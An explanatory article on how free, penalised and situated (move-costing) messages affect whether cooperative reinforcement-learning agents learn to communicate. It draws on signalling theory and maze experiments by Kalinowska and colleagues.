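# Cheap talk versus costly and situated signalling in cooperative multi-agent learning

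## What distinguishes cheap talk, costly signals and situated communication?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in an environment they share. Each agent usually sees only part of that environment, and a team can often do better if its members pass on what they have seen. The simplest design is what economists call cheap talk, in which agents can send messages without incurring a penalty or giving up a move. Some designers penalize each message, which makes it a costly signal. Others make an agent give up a move in the environment whenever it communicates, which is called situated communication. The choice can affect whether agents learn to communicate at all, how much they send, and whether what they have learned still works with a different partner.

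### Agents, rewards and partial views

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, a number the designer uses to mark outcomes as good or bad. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed so far. Training shifts the policy towards whatever brings more reward over time (see Wittner's 2026 survey, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine tenths of the same reward now. The value of a situation is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from then on.

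*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a corridor of three cells. The agent earns 1 on entering the last cell, each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.976. If the agent stood still there for one step, its value would fall by a tenth, to 0.9 × 0.976 = 0.878. This loss is an opportunity cost, and sending a message in situated communication has the same kind of cost.

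When several agents act together, each must predict partners whose observations it does not share. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private hint that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and receive a penalty if they split up. When the penalty is 2, the best plan is for each to follow its own hint, for an expected score of 5.36. When the penalty is 20, they do best to ignore their hints and always enter the same agreed door, for an expected score of 0. A planner who saw both hints would expect 6.0 in either case. A channel that let the rescuers pool their hints could therefore add at most 0.64 in the first version and 6.0 in the second, although the hints are equally good in both. A large gain from communication in an experiment may thus reflect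 how heavily the task penalises miscoordination as much as how well the agents communicate.

The rescuers have a shared reward, meaning both receive the same number, so neither gains by misleading the other. The representative studies described in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) use this setup. Agents that each learn from their own reward are self-interested, and their interests may conflict.

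### Four questions about a message

Messages differ first in whether they cost anything to send. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. The definition has barely changed since, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) applies nearly the same one to agents built on language models. "Costless" means only that sending the message has no direct effect on rewards. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that a costless message can still change everyone's rewards once the listener acts on it.

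Signals also differ in whether sending one uses up a move. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) formalises this distinction by giving an agent a set of environment actions and a set of communicative actions. If the agent chooses from the product of the two sets, each option pairs an environment action with a communicative one, so it can move and talk in the same step. If it chooses from their union, it must either move or talk at each step.

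Messages also differ in whether they bind the sender. A small game in Garrido-Merchán shows how binding can benefit the sender. One of the leader's two actions earns it more whatever the follower does, so when both players choose at the same time, the leader takes that action and earns 2. If the leader can visibly commit in advance to choosing between its actions with equal probability, the follower becomes willing to switch to the reply the leader prefers, and the leader earns an average of 3.5. Announcing this plan without being bound by it would not work, because the leader would still gain by playing its better action afterwards, and a sensible follower would expect it to.

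The fourth question is whether the environment fixes the message's meaning, which makes the message grounded, or the agents have to settle on a meaning themselves. In most learning experiments, the agents have to settle on one. Lazaridou and Baroni stress that the symbols have no meaning or rules of use when training begins.

| Arrangement | Does sending cost anything? | Does it use up a move? | Does it bind the sender? | Does the world fix its meaning? |
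|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free channel (cheap talk) | No | No | No | No |
| Message penalty | Yes, a fixed or rising deduction per message | No | No | No |
| Situated request | Only the lost step | Yes, for the agent that asks | No | No, the agents must still agree on what the answers mean |
| Binding proposal | Not necessarily | Depends on the task | Yes | Largely, since the proposal names an action that will follow |
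| Informative action | Whatever the action costs in the task | The move is itself the message | Yes, the action has already changed the world | In part: the effect is real, the reason for it is left to the observer |

Informative actions fit the scheme least well. Wittner compares them to ants' pheromone trails. Their main weakness, Wittner notes, is that an observer cannot easily tell an action meant as a signal from one that merely served the task.

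### Two uses of the word "situated"

The term "situated" comes from work on simulated populations. In *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (2003), Wagner, Reggia and colleagues sorted several dozen computer simulations by whether their agents were situated in an artificial world. A situated agent had to deal with food, predators or other agents other than by signalling, and its outputs had to be able to change the environment or its own internal state. Perceiving a world was not enough. Agents in the other simulations, which they called "nonsituated", only sent and received signals, typically with one agent encoding a meaning and another trying to decode it.

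Under the 2003 criterion, a simulation can be situated whether or not its agents must choose between signalling and moving. The situated simulations in the review include one by Angelo Cangelosi from 1999, in which agents learned to approach edible mushrooms and avoid poisonous ones. Each agent's neural network produced an action and a two-part signal together, so the agent could name a mushroom and move in the same step. In a simulation that Wagner published in 2000, which was also situated, an agent looking for food had to choose one of four options: do nothing, signal, wander, or move towards a signal.

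*Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) uses "situated" in a narrower sense. Its experiments pair a speaker that sees a whole maze with a listener that moves through it and sees little or nothing. In the unsituated version, the listener passively receives a one-symbol message at every step, whether it needs one or not. In the situated version, the listener must request each message by spending the previous step on "stay in place". Each request therefore delays it by one step, which lowers the value of reaching the goal by about one per cent, since the discount factor in these mazes is 0.99. Pairs trained this way ended up exchanging the fewest messages.

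The passive listener would arguably also count as situated under the 2003 criterion, since it acts on a world and receives signals. Kalinowska and colleagues acknowledge that their definition departs slightly from the original and attribute this to the unequal roles in their task, where the listener cannot send signals and the speaker cannot move. Their narrower definition is the useful one for comparing costs, because an opportunity cost arises only when an agent must choose between communicating and acting. In Cope and McBurney's terms, the 2003 criterion allows either the product or the union of the two action sets, while the later definition requires the union.

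The same review uses "grounded" more loosely than the table does. Wagner and colleagues call a signal grounded once it is somehow tied to the organism or its surroundings, as when a population comes to use an arbitrary call for food. Such a call is still conventional, since another call would have worked just as well.

### Why a price per message is not a costly signal

"Costly signal" has a technical meaning in economics that a message penalty does not satisfy. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could tell productive applicants from less productive ones when everyone would claim to be productive. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Schooling adds nothing to their productivity, but a level y costs the first group y and the second only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches some threshold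 and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers forgo schooling if the threshold is above 1, because 2 minus the threshold is then less than 1. The more productive workers enrol if the threshold is below 2, because 2 minus half the threshold is then more than 1. With any threshold between 1 and 2, schooling therefore reveals which group a worker belongs to.

If schooling costs y for both groups, the less productive still stay away only if the threshold is above 1, but the more productive now enrol only if it is below 1. No threshold meets both conditions, so schooling cannot separate the groups, however expensive it becomes. This is why Spence calls the difference in cost a critical assumption.

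Message penalties are usually flat. In the mazes of Kalinowska and colleagues, the speaker incurs the same penalty for every symbol except the null symbol, whatever it has seen, so the penalty cannot show that the speaker is honest. It doesn't need to, because both agents earn 1 when the listener reaches the goal and the speaker has no motive to mislead. The penalty can make silence attractive, and it makes the agents' interests differ slightly because it falls on the speaker alone.

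The distinction matters more when agents are self-interested. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) treats cheap talk as the special case of a signalling game in which the message does not affect payoffs, and notes that it conveys nothing if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) similarly proves that free messages are uninformative in a model of conflict where every type of sender prefers a more cooperative receiver. In that model, an arbitrarily small difference in cost between the types is enough to restore some information.

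A flat cost can still make signals informative between agents with different interests. In Wagner's food simulation, an agent could collect food only if another agent stood in the same cell. When signals cost nothing, agents signalled all the time to attract company, and receivers learned to ignore them. Adding a fitness cost to each signal made the signals informative, though the review's description gives no indication that the cost varied between agents. The benefit probably varied instead, since only an agent next to food would gain immediately from a visitor. Spence's workers all stood to gain the same higher wage, so only a difference in cost could separate them. For a costly signal to distinguish senders, the balance of benefit and cost must differ between them.

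According to Garrido-Merchán, bandwidth budgets, lost action slots and delays could play the role that schooling plays in Spence's model, if different agents value the resource differently. Spence listed time among the costs of signalling. A lost step could therefore serve as a costly signal if it hurt some senders more than others. The situated request in the mazes does not work this way, because the agent that loses the step is the one asking for information, and its loss is not evidence about the agent that answers.

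### The two-state example

Garrido-Merchán describes the smallest case in which a message can help, with two equally likely states, A and B. A sender observes the state, but a receiver cannot. The receiver picks one of two actions, and both agents earn 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the receiver has to guess, and each agent's expected payoff is 0.5.

Suppose the sender now has two free symbols. It sends the first for A and the second for B, and the receiver acts accordingly, so both earn 1 every time. This mapping from states to symbols and from symbols to actions is a protocol. It is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could do better by changing only its own part.

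The reversed code, with the second symbol for A and the first for B, works equally well if both agents use it. Farrell and Rabin make the same point with a job applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. The rewards don't favour one code over another, so separate training runs may settle on different ones.

In another equilibrium, the channel is useless. The sender picks symbols at random, so the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them, and because the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to make them informative. Both still get a payoff of 0.5. Game theorists call this babbling, and it exists in every cheap talk game. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd as a prediction about people who share a language, since people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Agents that begin with meaningless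 symbols have no usual meaning to start from, so this argument does not apply to them.

Learning also starts from babbling, and Cope and McBurney explain why this is a difficulty for both agents. A beginner sender emits random symbols, so the receiver's best estimate of the state is the same after every symbol and it learns nothing from them. A beginner receiver acts at random, so the sender's expected reward is the same whatever it sends. In the two-state game, the expected reward is 0.5 if either agent is random, whatever the other does. Communication starts only when a slightly informative sender happens to meet a slightly responsive receiver. Garrido-Merchán therefore describes a run that ends with an unused channel as having converged, but to the wrong equilibrium, which a larger channel would not fix.

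A variant by Cope and McBurney adds an opportunity cost. The speaker can either signal or do something else that earns the team a reward u. If it never signals, the listener must guess between two states, and the team expects u + 0.5. If it always signals and the code works, the team earns 1. Always signalling is therefore better when u is below 0.5, which is what communication was worth in the free version. This calculation assumes that silence carries no information. If the team instead let silence stand for A and used a signal only for B, the listener would still be right every time and the speaker would collect u in half the cases. The total would be 1 + u/2, which is better than never signalling for any u below 1. An opportunity cost can thus favour codes in which silence carries meaning.

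A rise in reward does not by itself show that agents have stopped babbling. Lazaridou and Baroni report a warning from Ryan Lowe and co-workers that a drop in performance when the channel is removed also proves little, because the channel's extra network capacity may have helped the agents learn even if it carried no messages. Two measurements are more direct. Positive signalling is the degree to which a sender's messages depend on what it has seen or is about to do, and positive listening is the degree to which messages change what the receiver does. A protocol needs both, because even a perfectly informative sender achieves nothing if the receiver ignores it.

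### Four meanings of "reliable cooperation"

Experimenters who report that one arrangement makes cooperation more reliable may mean any of four things. The simplest is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the team completes its task. In the mazes of Kalinowska and colleagues, an episode earns 1 if the listener reaches the goal within 100 steps, so the average return is the success rate. This doesn't measure how well the team did the task, so the researchers also score the path by dividing the nine steps of the shortest route by the steps taken. A pair that always arrives after 18 steps has a success rate of 100% and a path score of 0.5.

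Consistency across training runs is a different property. Learning starts from random initial values, so an arrangement that works well in one run may fail in the next. An average success rate of 0.5 over ten runs could mean ten mediocre pairs, or five perfect pairs and five that never learned to communicate. Kalinowska and colleagues trained ten pairs for each setting of their learning algorithm and plotted both the average and the best pair. The best pair shows what an arrangement makes possible, while the average is closer to what a designer should expect. Even the average is a somewhat high estimate, because it comes from the best-performing setting.

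A third meaning is economy, or sparsity, which refers to how few messages the team needs. Kalinowska and colleagues measure it by taking the negative logarithm of the number of non-null messages in each episode and averaging over episodes. One message scores 0, two score −0.7 and nine score −2.2. A pair that sent nothing would score infinity, so the number is meaningful only alongside the success rate. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) shows that a team can send far less and still fail in most episodes. Without any penalty on communication, its agents sent 2,891 bits per episode and succeeded in 35.2 per cent of episodes. With two penalties combined, they sent 800 bits, nearly three quarters less, and succeeded in 38.8 per cent.

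Lastly, cooperation may not survive a change of partner. Most experiments test agents in self-play, with the partner they trained with, while cross-play pairs agents from separate runs. In the two-state game, runs that settle on either code score a perfect 1 in self-play. But if a sender trained on one code is paired with a receiver trained on the reversed code, the receiver chooses the wrong action every time and the pair earns 0, which is worse than guessing. If half of all runs settle on each code, randomly matched senders and receivers from different runs will average about 0.5, the same as if they had no channel.

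## What happened when the same mazes were played with free, penalised and situated messages?

Kalinowska and colleagues compared free, penalised and situated messages most directly, training the same kinds of speaker and listener in the same mazes under each arrangement. Pairs using free messages or situated requests succeeded reliably in nearly every setting, and situated pairs exchanged the fewest messages. Fixed penalties kept many pairs from learning the task. Penalties that rose during training avoided this problem, but the pairs then sent almost as many messages as they did when messages were free.

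Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues published the work in stages. Their conference paper *Towards Situated Communication in Multi-Step Interactions* (2022) compared free and situated messages. *Communication Emergence in a Goal-Oriented Environment*, also a conference paper, tested messages sent only at the start of an episode. The workshop paper *Situated Communication* compared situated messages with penalised ones, and *Over-communicate no more* tested all the conditions in three mazes.

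### An earlier maze study with one free message

The mazes build on a simpler experiment by Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*. A sender saw the goal's location on a five-by-five grid and sent one free symbol at the start. The receiver saw that symbol and its own location at every later step, and both agents earned a reward of 1 if the receiver reached the goal. Each episode could end at random after any step, and the average length was three, five or ten steps, depending on the setting. This rewarded short routes but put no pressure on communication, because the message didn't take up a step.

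Pairs did about as well as a single agent that could see the goal. In four of the five wall layouts, returns rose with each added symbol until there were eight or nine, then levelled off. In the fifth, they peaked at about four symbols. These numbers roughly match the number of shortest routes needed to pass through every possible goal, which is eight in those four layouts and four in the fifth. With fewer symbols than that, one symbol came to stand for a whole region, and the receiver often searched that region until it found the goal.

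Kajić and colleagues thus showed that a free message can guide a partner well even when it doesn't specify the goal's exact location. But every episode contained one message (or one per sender, with several senders), so the agents never had to decide whether or when to communicate. In the 2022 experiments, agents had to make that decision.

### The mazes and the agents

In the later mazes, the speaker sees the walls, the goal and the listener at every step, on a map that turns to match the direction the listener is facing. It chooses one of five symbols, 0 to 4, where 0 is the null symbol. The listener can move in four directions or stay in place. In one version the listener sees only the speaker's symbol, and in the other it also sees the row of three cells directly ahead. Kalinowska and colleagues trained each version with and without memory. Agents without memory must act only on what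 they currently observe.

The T-maze has three junctions on a seven-by-seven grid. The listener starts in the middle of the bottom edge, and the goal is in one of the four corners. The shortest route takes nine moves: three up to the first junction, three sideways to the second, and three up or down to the corner. The second maze, called dead ends, has five possible goals at the ends of corridors, and its shortest routes average 8.4 moves. The third maze, called four rooms, has 32 possible goals. One symbol can identify any goal in the first two mazes. Identifying any goal in the third would take at least three symbols, since two allow only 25 combinations.

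Both agents earn 1 if the listener arrives within 100 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. They learn by neural fitted Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much discounted reward will follow each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it acts at random 1 per cent of the time in order to explore. The training target for each estimate is

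Q(λ) = (1 − λ) × [Q⁽¹⁾ + λQ⁽²⁾ + λ²Q⁽³⁾ + …],

where Q⁽ⁿ⁾ combines the rewards actually received over the next n steps with the network's own estimate of what comes after them. With λ at 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The average look-ahead is ten steps, about the length of a T-maze route, so a success at the goal can quickly raise the estimated value of messages sent near the start.

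The two agents share no network weights and no gradients, which are used to adjust the weights. Some other designs pass gradients from the listener back through the channel to improve the speaker's messages, but here the speaker learns only from the reward.

The researchers tried two learning rates and two sizes for the network's summary of the maze, with ten pairs for each setting. They measured success rate, path score and sparsity, and used the average path score to choose which setting to report. The reported pairs therefore come from the settings that produced the shortest routes, which may not be the ones that produced the fewest messages.

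### What each message cost

Under a fixed penalty, the speaker lost 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for each symbol other than the null symbol. Two other schedules started at zero and rose in stages. The gradual one rose by 0.01 at each stage, while the steeper one rose to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3. A pair moved to the next stage after 2 or 5 million training steps if its success rate had reached 92, 95 or 97 per cent, depending on the version. If it never reached that rate, it moved on after 15 million steps.

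In the situated condition, each request took up one of the listener's steps, and discounting lets us compare that loss with the penalties. A reward that arrives after nine steps is worth 0.99⁹, or 0.914. Two requests delay it to the eleventh step, when it is worth 0.895, so together they reduce its value by about 0.018. The table applies the same calculation to a T-maze route with two messages and one with nine, ignoring the slight discount on the penalties.

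| Arrangement | Cost of two messages | Cost of nine messages | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| Fixed penalty of 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | Speaker |
| Fixed penalty of 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Speaker |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Speaker |
| Situated requests | 0.018 | 0.079 | Both agents |

A lost step therefore reduces the reward by about as much as the smallest penalty. Kalinowska and colleagues used the 0.05 penalty in their main comparison because it seemed to work best of the three. That penalty is more than five times the reward lost by making a request.

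### One episode in the T-maze

Kalinowska and colleagues illustrate situated communication with an 11-step episode of nine moves and two requests for a message. The listener can see the three cells ahead. It moves up the first corridor without help because the walls leave only one sensible way to go. At the junction it could turn left or right, so it requests a message by staying in place for a step. When the speaker's symbol arrives, the listener turns and follows the next corridor to the second junction. It makes another request there, then turns and continues to the goal.

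Listeners that could see ahead learned to make about 2.06 requests per episode, where the minimum without memory is 2. Listeners that could see nothing needed an instruction for every move, and made about 9.76 requests against a minimum of 9. The conference paper gives these averages alongside results for its best pairs, so a typical pair may have done somewhat worse.

Situated communication has no benefit for a blind listener. With free messages, the listener can finish in nine steps using nine symbols. If it must spend a step asking for each symbol, it still needs nine but takes 18 steps. Having to ask can reduce communication only when the listener has another source of information, such as a view of the corridor, that makes some messages unnecessary.

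Path scores are harder to compare between conditions because none of the papers states whether steps spent asking count towards the route. If they do, the 11-step episode scores 9/11, or 0.82, and a blind listener can score no more than 0.5. Yet the researchers describe both kinds of listener as learning the shortest path, which suggests that they meant moves alone.

### Results in the T-maze

The conference experiments included pairs whose channel was switched off, which shows how much the listener could do alone. A blind listener without memory could not solve the task at all. One that could see ahead reached the goal in about a quarter of episodes, as it would if it always went to the same corner. With memory as well, it could search the maze and reliably find the goal, but the best such pairs had a path score of only about 0.45. Even a perfect search would average only 0.55, because visiting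 the corners in the most efficient order takes 9, 15, 27 or 33 steps, depending on where the goal is.

A high success rate is therefore good evidence that the messages work when the listener has no memory. But a listener with both memory and a view can succeed by searching, so communication mainly affects how quickly it arrives.

With free messages, all pairs in the T-maze learned to reach the goal reliably, and the best pairs took the shortest route. Speakers had no reason to be brief and sent about one symbol per step. Without memory, each symbol indicated the listener's next move, and several symbols sometimes meant the same thing. When the listener could see ahead, a symbol's meaning could depend on the view, so the same symbol could mean "go forward" in a corridor and "turn right" at a junction. Speakers with memory sometimes announced the turn at the first junction in advance by repeating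 one symbol for the first four steps.

Kalinowska and colleagues found that fixed penalties impaired learning most in agents without memory. Very few penalised pairs of this kind learned to solve the task reliably, and only a few came close to the shortest route. Their speakers went quiet early in training, before the pair had a working code. The pairs that did succeed used fewer symbols than free-talking pairs. Adding memory helped more pairs find the shortest route, although penalised pairs still struggled more than free-talking ones. The best penalised pairs with memory sent many symbols per episode, so the penalty made learning harder for pairs with memory without making the successful ones concise.

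The rising penalties were meant to let a pair develop a code while messages were still free. The pairs did develop one, and they succeeded as reliably as pairs that never faced a penalty. But they sent only slightly fewer messages, and the number barely changed as the penalty went up. Kalinowska and colleagues suggest that a pair is unlikely to change a code that already works. The incentive to change was considerable, since at a penalty of 0.05, cutting nine penalised symbols to two would reduce the speaker's penalty by 0.35 per episode, over a third of the reward for reaching the goal.

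*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, describes two agents that receive a penalty for speaking, which increases during training, and a separate penalty that discourages them from never speaking. The maze experiments had no penalty for silence and relied on the free first stage to get communication started.

Situated pairs succeeded about as often as free-talking pairs and used the fewest messages. Their listeners asked often at first and less as training went on. In the conference papers, the best situated pairs also found the shortest route sooner than the best free-talking pairs. The later paper, which averages over ten pairs, reports only that the two learning patterns were similar. Together, the papers give good evidence that having to ask did not slow learning in the T-maze, and weaker evidence that it sped learning up.

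The situated pairs were less concise than they could have been. A listener with memory could ask once at the start, receive a symbol for the correct corner and remember the way, but these listeners kept asking at the junctions, where they could act on the answer immediately.

### Results in dead ends and four rooms

For the other two mazes, the researchers trained only agents with memory and listeners that could see ahead, because the view is less informative there than in the T-maze. In the T-maze, a listener that sees an open corridor ahead can always go straight. In the dead-ends maze, the first junction also looks like a corridor, but the listener has to turn there for four of the five goals. In the four-rooms maze, the listener can tell little from its view about which of the 32 places holds the goal.

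Free-talking pairs did about as well in four rooms as in the T-maze, but the dead ends maze was harder, and some free-talking pairs failed to learn it. In the earlier conference experiments, even the best free-talking pair without memory did not reach the optimal solution in dead ends. Situated pairs reached the goal reliably in all three mazes while using the fewest messages, so they were more reliable than free-talking pairs in dead ends. Much as in the T-maze, the rising penalty preserved success but saved few messages.

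In some mazes, situated pairs took slightly more steps than other pairs. The extra steps may be the requests themselves. They may also mean that listeners sometimes explored a corridor to avoid asking about it, which would reduce the message count without improving communication. A run with the channel switched off would show how much these listeners could achieve by searching alone. The papers report such a run only for the T-maze, so the evidence that situated pairs communicate well with few messages is strongest there, where the requests cluster at the junctions and their number is close to the minimum.

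### One message at the start or one at every step

Another experiment varied when the speaker sent free messages. In one version, it sent a new symbol at every step, as before. In the other, it composed a message of one, two or three symbols at the start of the episode, and the listener saw that message throughout. All the agents had memory. There were only four possible goals, so even a single symbol, which could take five values, could have identified the right corner.

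Kalinowska and colleagues found that listeners that could see ahead learned to reach the goal whether messages came upfront or at every step, but pairs using upfront messages learned slowly and were less likely to find the shortest route. With one upfront symbol, even the best pairs took 12 steps. Their symbols seemed to indicate whether to go left or right at the first junction but not which way to turn at the second. That would explain the 12 steps, because a listener that knows only the correct side takes 9 steps if it tries the correct corner first and 15 if it doesn't, for an average of 12. With three symbols, the best pair settled on four distinct messages for the four corners, but the average pair still did worse than pairs that communicated at every step.

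Blind listeners failed to solve the task with upfront messages but succeeded with step-by-step instructions. The researchers concluded that agents learn to communicate more easily when they can use the information immediately. This fits with the situated listeners' habit of asking at junctions even when they could have asked earlier.

Comparison with Kajić and colleagues' results suggests that upfront messages may have failed mainly because the listener didn't know where it was, rather than because the messages came early. The pairs in that study also relied on a single message at the start, and many learned optimal routes. But the receiver always knew its location, so it only had to learn which way to go from each cell for each symbol. A blind listener in the T-maze has to learn what the message means and also keep track of how far it has walked. Step-by-step messages remove the need to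 keep track, because the speaker can see where the listener is and correct it after a wrong turn.

### What else differed between the conditions

The penalised and situated conditions differed in more than whether communication incurred a penalty or a delay. The penalty applied only to the speaker, who decided when to incur it. In the situated condition, the listener decided when to incur the delay, which reduced the value of the reward for both agents. The speaker could not refuse to answer and had no reason to stay quiet, and it produced a symbol at every step, whether or not the listener had asked for one. Situated communication may have worked better because losing a step is more effective than a penalty, because the agent that needed the information was in control, or because the speaker never had a reason to fall silent.

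Two other conditions could separate these explanations. The listener could request messages with neither a deduction nor a lost step, or with a deduction of 0.01 per request but no lost step. If it asked just as sparingly in the second condition, the lost step would not be essential. The papers report neither test.

The difference in size is probably not the whole explanation. The smallest penalty reduced reward by about as much as a lost step did, and Kalinowska and colleagues describe learning as difficult under fixed penalties generally. A penalty of 0.05 also seemed to work better than one of 0.01, which is odd because a smaller penalty should interfere less with learning. This may be chance, since there were only ten pairs per setting. Most of the results appear only as learning curves, so the order of the conditions is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

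The selection method, if anything, favoured the penalties. The researchers tried three fixed penalties and several versions of the rising schedule, then carried the better performers into the main comparison, while the situated condition had no penalty to tune. But because they chose settings by path score, they may have passed over some penalised pairs that communicated less but took longer routes.

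Silence also worked differently in the two conditions. Under a penalty, the listener still receives the null symbol, so the pair could give it a meaning and use it for free. Because the speaker's map turns with the listener, seven of the nine moves in the T-maze are simply "forward". If the null symbol meant "forward", a blind listener would need only two paid symbols per episode, one for each turn, although the researchers give nine messages as the optimum. A listener that could see the corridors would need even fewer. The null symbol could mean "turn right" at a junction and a paid symbol "turn left", which comes to one paid symbol per episode on average. (For the corner that takes two right turns, the speaker would pay nothing.)

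Penalised pairs could therefore have used codes with lower penalties than the published optimum implies, but most did not find them. The poor results for penalties thus look more like a failure of learning than a limit on what the pairs could express.

Counting symbols can also exaggerate how much free-talking pairs communicate, since a listener may ignore many of the symbols it receives. Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, measured influence instead. Two agents with a free channel played a version of Pong with two balls, and a game in which they collected targets before a timer ran out. At each step, the researchers replaced the incoming message with every alternative and measured how much the receiver's choice of action changed. Although the channel was open at every step, messages mattered only when the agents could not succeed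 without coordinating, such as when neither could reach both balls. A passive listener might likewise have ignored some of the messages that situated pairs did not send in the mazes.

The mazes also gave the agents unequal roles, since only the speaker knew where the goal was and only the listener could move. The speaker had no work of its own to interrupt, and the listener had nothing to report. In many teams, every member has both information and work to do. An agent would have to judge whether its partner needed the information enough to justify giving up a move, often without seeing what the partner could see. A listener that asks for help when it is unsure faces an easier decision.

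### Two-way versions and replications

In all three of their full 2022 papers, Kalinowska and colleagues said they were still working on a version in which both agents move and communicate. They suggested that it might fix the slightly longer routes of situated pairs. Kalinowska's dissertation, *Human-Machine Communication in Assistive and Rehabilitation Robotics* (2023), repeated the maze study and still called the two-way version ongoing. Neither that version nor an independent replication of the three-way comparison appears to have been published.

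The maze agents needed thousands of interactions to agree on a code, which is too many for a human partner. The dissertation's follow-up experiment addressed this separate problem. Two people created five sets of signals by sipping and puffing on a pressure-sensitive straw, and a neural network learned to translate each set into four commands for a simulated robot. It identified between 83 and 95 per cent of the commands correctly. The experiment does not show which kind of cost works best, because the network learned from labelled examples and the signals had no cost. Kalinowska also mentions that two simulated agents could agree on a code within tens of interactions if the speaker had already been trained to read the map and plan a route. Much of the difficulty in the mazes may therefore come from training two agents from scratch at the same time.

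Cope and McBurney's work has some elements of the missing two-way test. Signalling has an opportunity cost in their theoretical model, and the agents in their simulation must communicate to collect resources. But they tested whether agents learn to communicate more easily if they can imitate useful signals that already exist in the environment, and did not compare free, penalised and situated messages. Wolff and colleagues let both agents move and talk, but the agents never had to give up a move to talk.

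## Why can a price on messages stop agents from learning to talk?

With a fixed penalty of 0.05 per symbol, a speaker in the T-maze could send nine symbols, lose 0.45 and still earn a net reward, because the listener's arrival is worth about 0.9. Few of the penalised pairs without memory learned to do this, probably because a message has no value until the listener responds to it, while the speaker is penalised for sending it from the first step of training. An untrained speaker therefore does better by staying silent, which leaves the listener with no messages to learn from.

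### The joint exploration problem

Speakers and listeners each need the other to have learned something first, even when messages are free. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues call this a joint exploration problem in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The two-state game shows how weak the first incentives are. Suppose the sender picks the symbol that fits a particular code with probability 0.5 + a, and the receiver acts on the symbol as that code prescribes with probability 0.5 + b. Their expected reward is then

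0.5 + 2ab.

The gain over guessing is zero if either agent is random and tiny if both are nearly random. With a and b at 0.05, it is 0.005. The reward in each round is either 0 or 1, so chance easily hides such a small gain. The standard error of the average reward falls to 0.005 only after about 10,000 rounds.

Eccles and colleagues explain why a slight leaning towards a code may not grow. If the listener has a single best action without messages, it should ignore messages that are nearly random. Suppose state A occurs 70 per cent of the time, so a listener without information always guesses A. It should switch its guess to B only if the symbol for B makes B more likely than A, which requires the speaker's symbols to be right more than 70 per cent of the time. Some training methods make this worse by rewarding agents for acting unpredictably, which encourages exploration but also pushes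 the speaker's symbols back towards random.

### What a penalty adds

Suppose the sender can now stay silent for free or pay 0.05 to send a symbol. Silence leaves the receiver guessing, so it earns the sender 0.5. With a and b at 0.05, sending a symbol earns 0.5 + 0.005 − 0.05, or 0.455. Even a sender that used the code perfectly would earn only 0.5 + b − 0.05, so sending a symbol earns more than silence only if the receiver already follows the code more than 55 per cent of the time.

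The sender can also detect the penalty sooner than the benefit. The standard error falls to 0.05, the size of the penalty, after about 100 rounds, but takes about 10,000 to fall to 0.005, the size of the gain. The sender therefore tends to learn to stay silent before it learns what to say. The receiver then gets no symbols to learn from, so b stays near 0 and silence remains the sender's best choice, even though a working code would give it 0.95 per round.

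In the mazes, untrained speakers lose more to the penalty. A speaker that chose at random among the five symbols would be penalised on four steps out of five. Over a failed episode of 100 steps, a penalty of 0.05 would reduce its discounted return by about 2.5, while reaching the goal adds at most 1. Even the smallest penalty, 0.01, would reduce the return by about 0.5. This may explain why a penalty about the size of a lost step could make learning difficult. Once the speaker has gone quiet, random exploration does little to restore communication. At an exploration rate of 1 per cent, the speaker sends less than one penalised symbol per 100 steps on average, and that symbol is random.

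### Why a lost move costs little at first

The cost of waiting depends on how well the pair is doing. If V is the discounted reward the listener can expect from its present situation, waiting one step reduces it to γV, where γ is the discount factor. The loss is

V − γV = (1 − γ)V.

In the mazes, γ is 0.99, so an agent loses 1 per cent of V with each request. The table compares this loss with a fixed penalty, ignoring the 100-step limit on episodes.

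| Stage of training | Expected reward V | Cost of one request | Fixed penalty for one symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair almost never reaches the goal | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| It succeeds about half the time | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 0.05 |
| It always takes the shortest T-maze route | 0.914 | 0.0091 | 0.05 |

Early in training, the listener therefore loses almost nothing by asking, and has little reason to stop before the answers become useful. Unlike penalties, requests also cannot push the total reward below zero. As the pair improves, each unnecessary request reduces the reward by more, so the listener has a growing reason to avoid it.

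Situated listeners in the mazes asked often at first and less later, which fits this explanation, but Kalinowska and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would penalise the speaker by 1 per cent of the pair's current expected reward for each symbol. If the explanation is right, this penalty should do much less damage than a fixed one.

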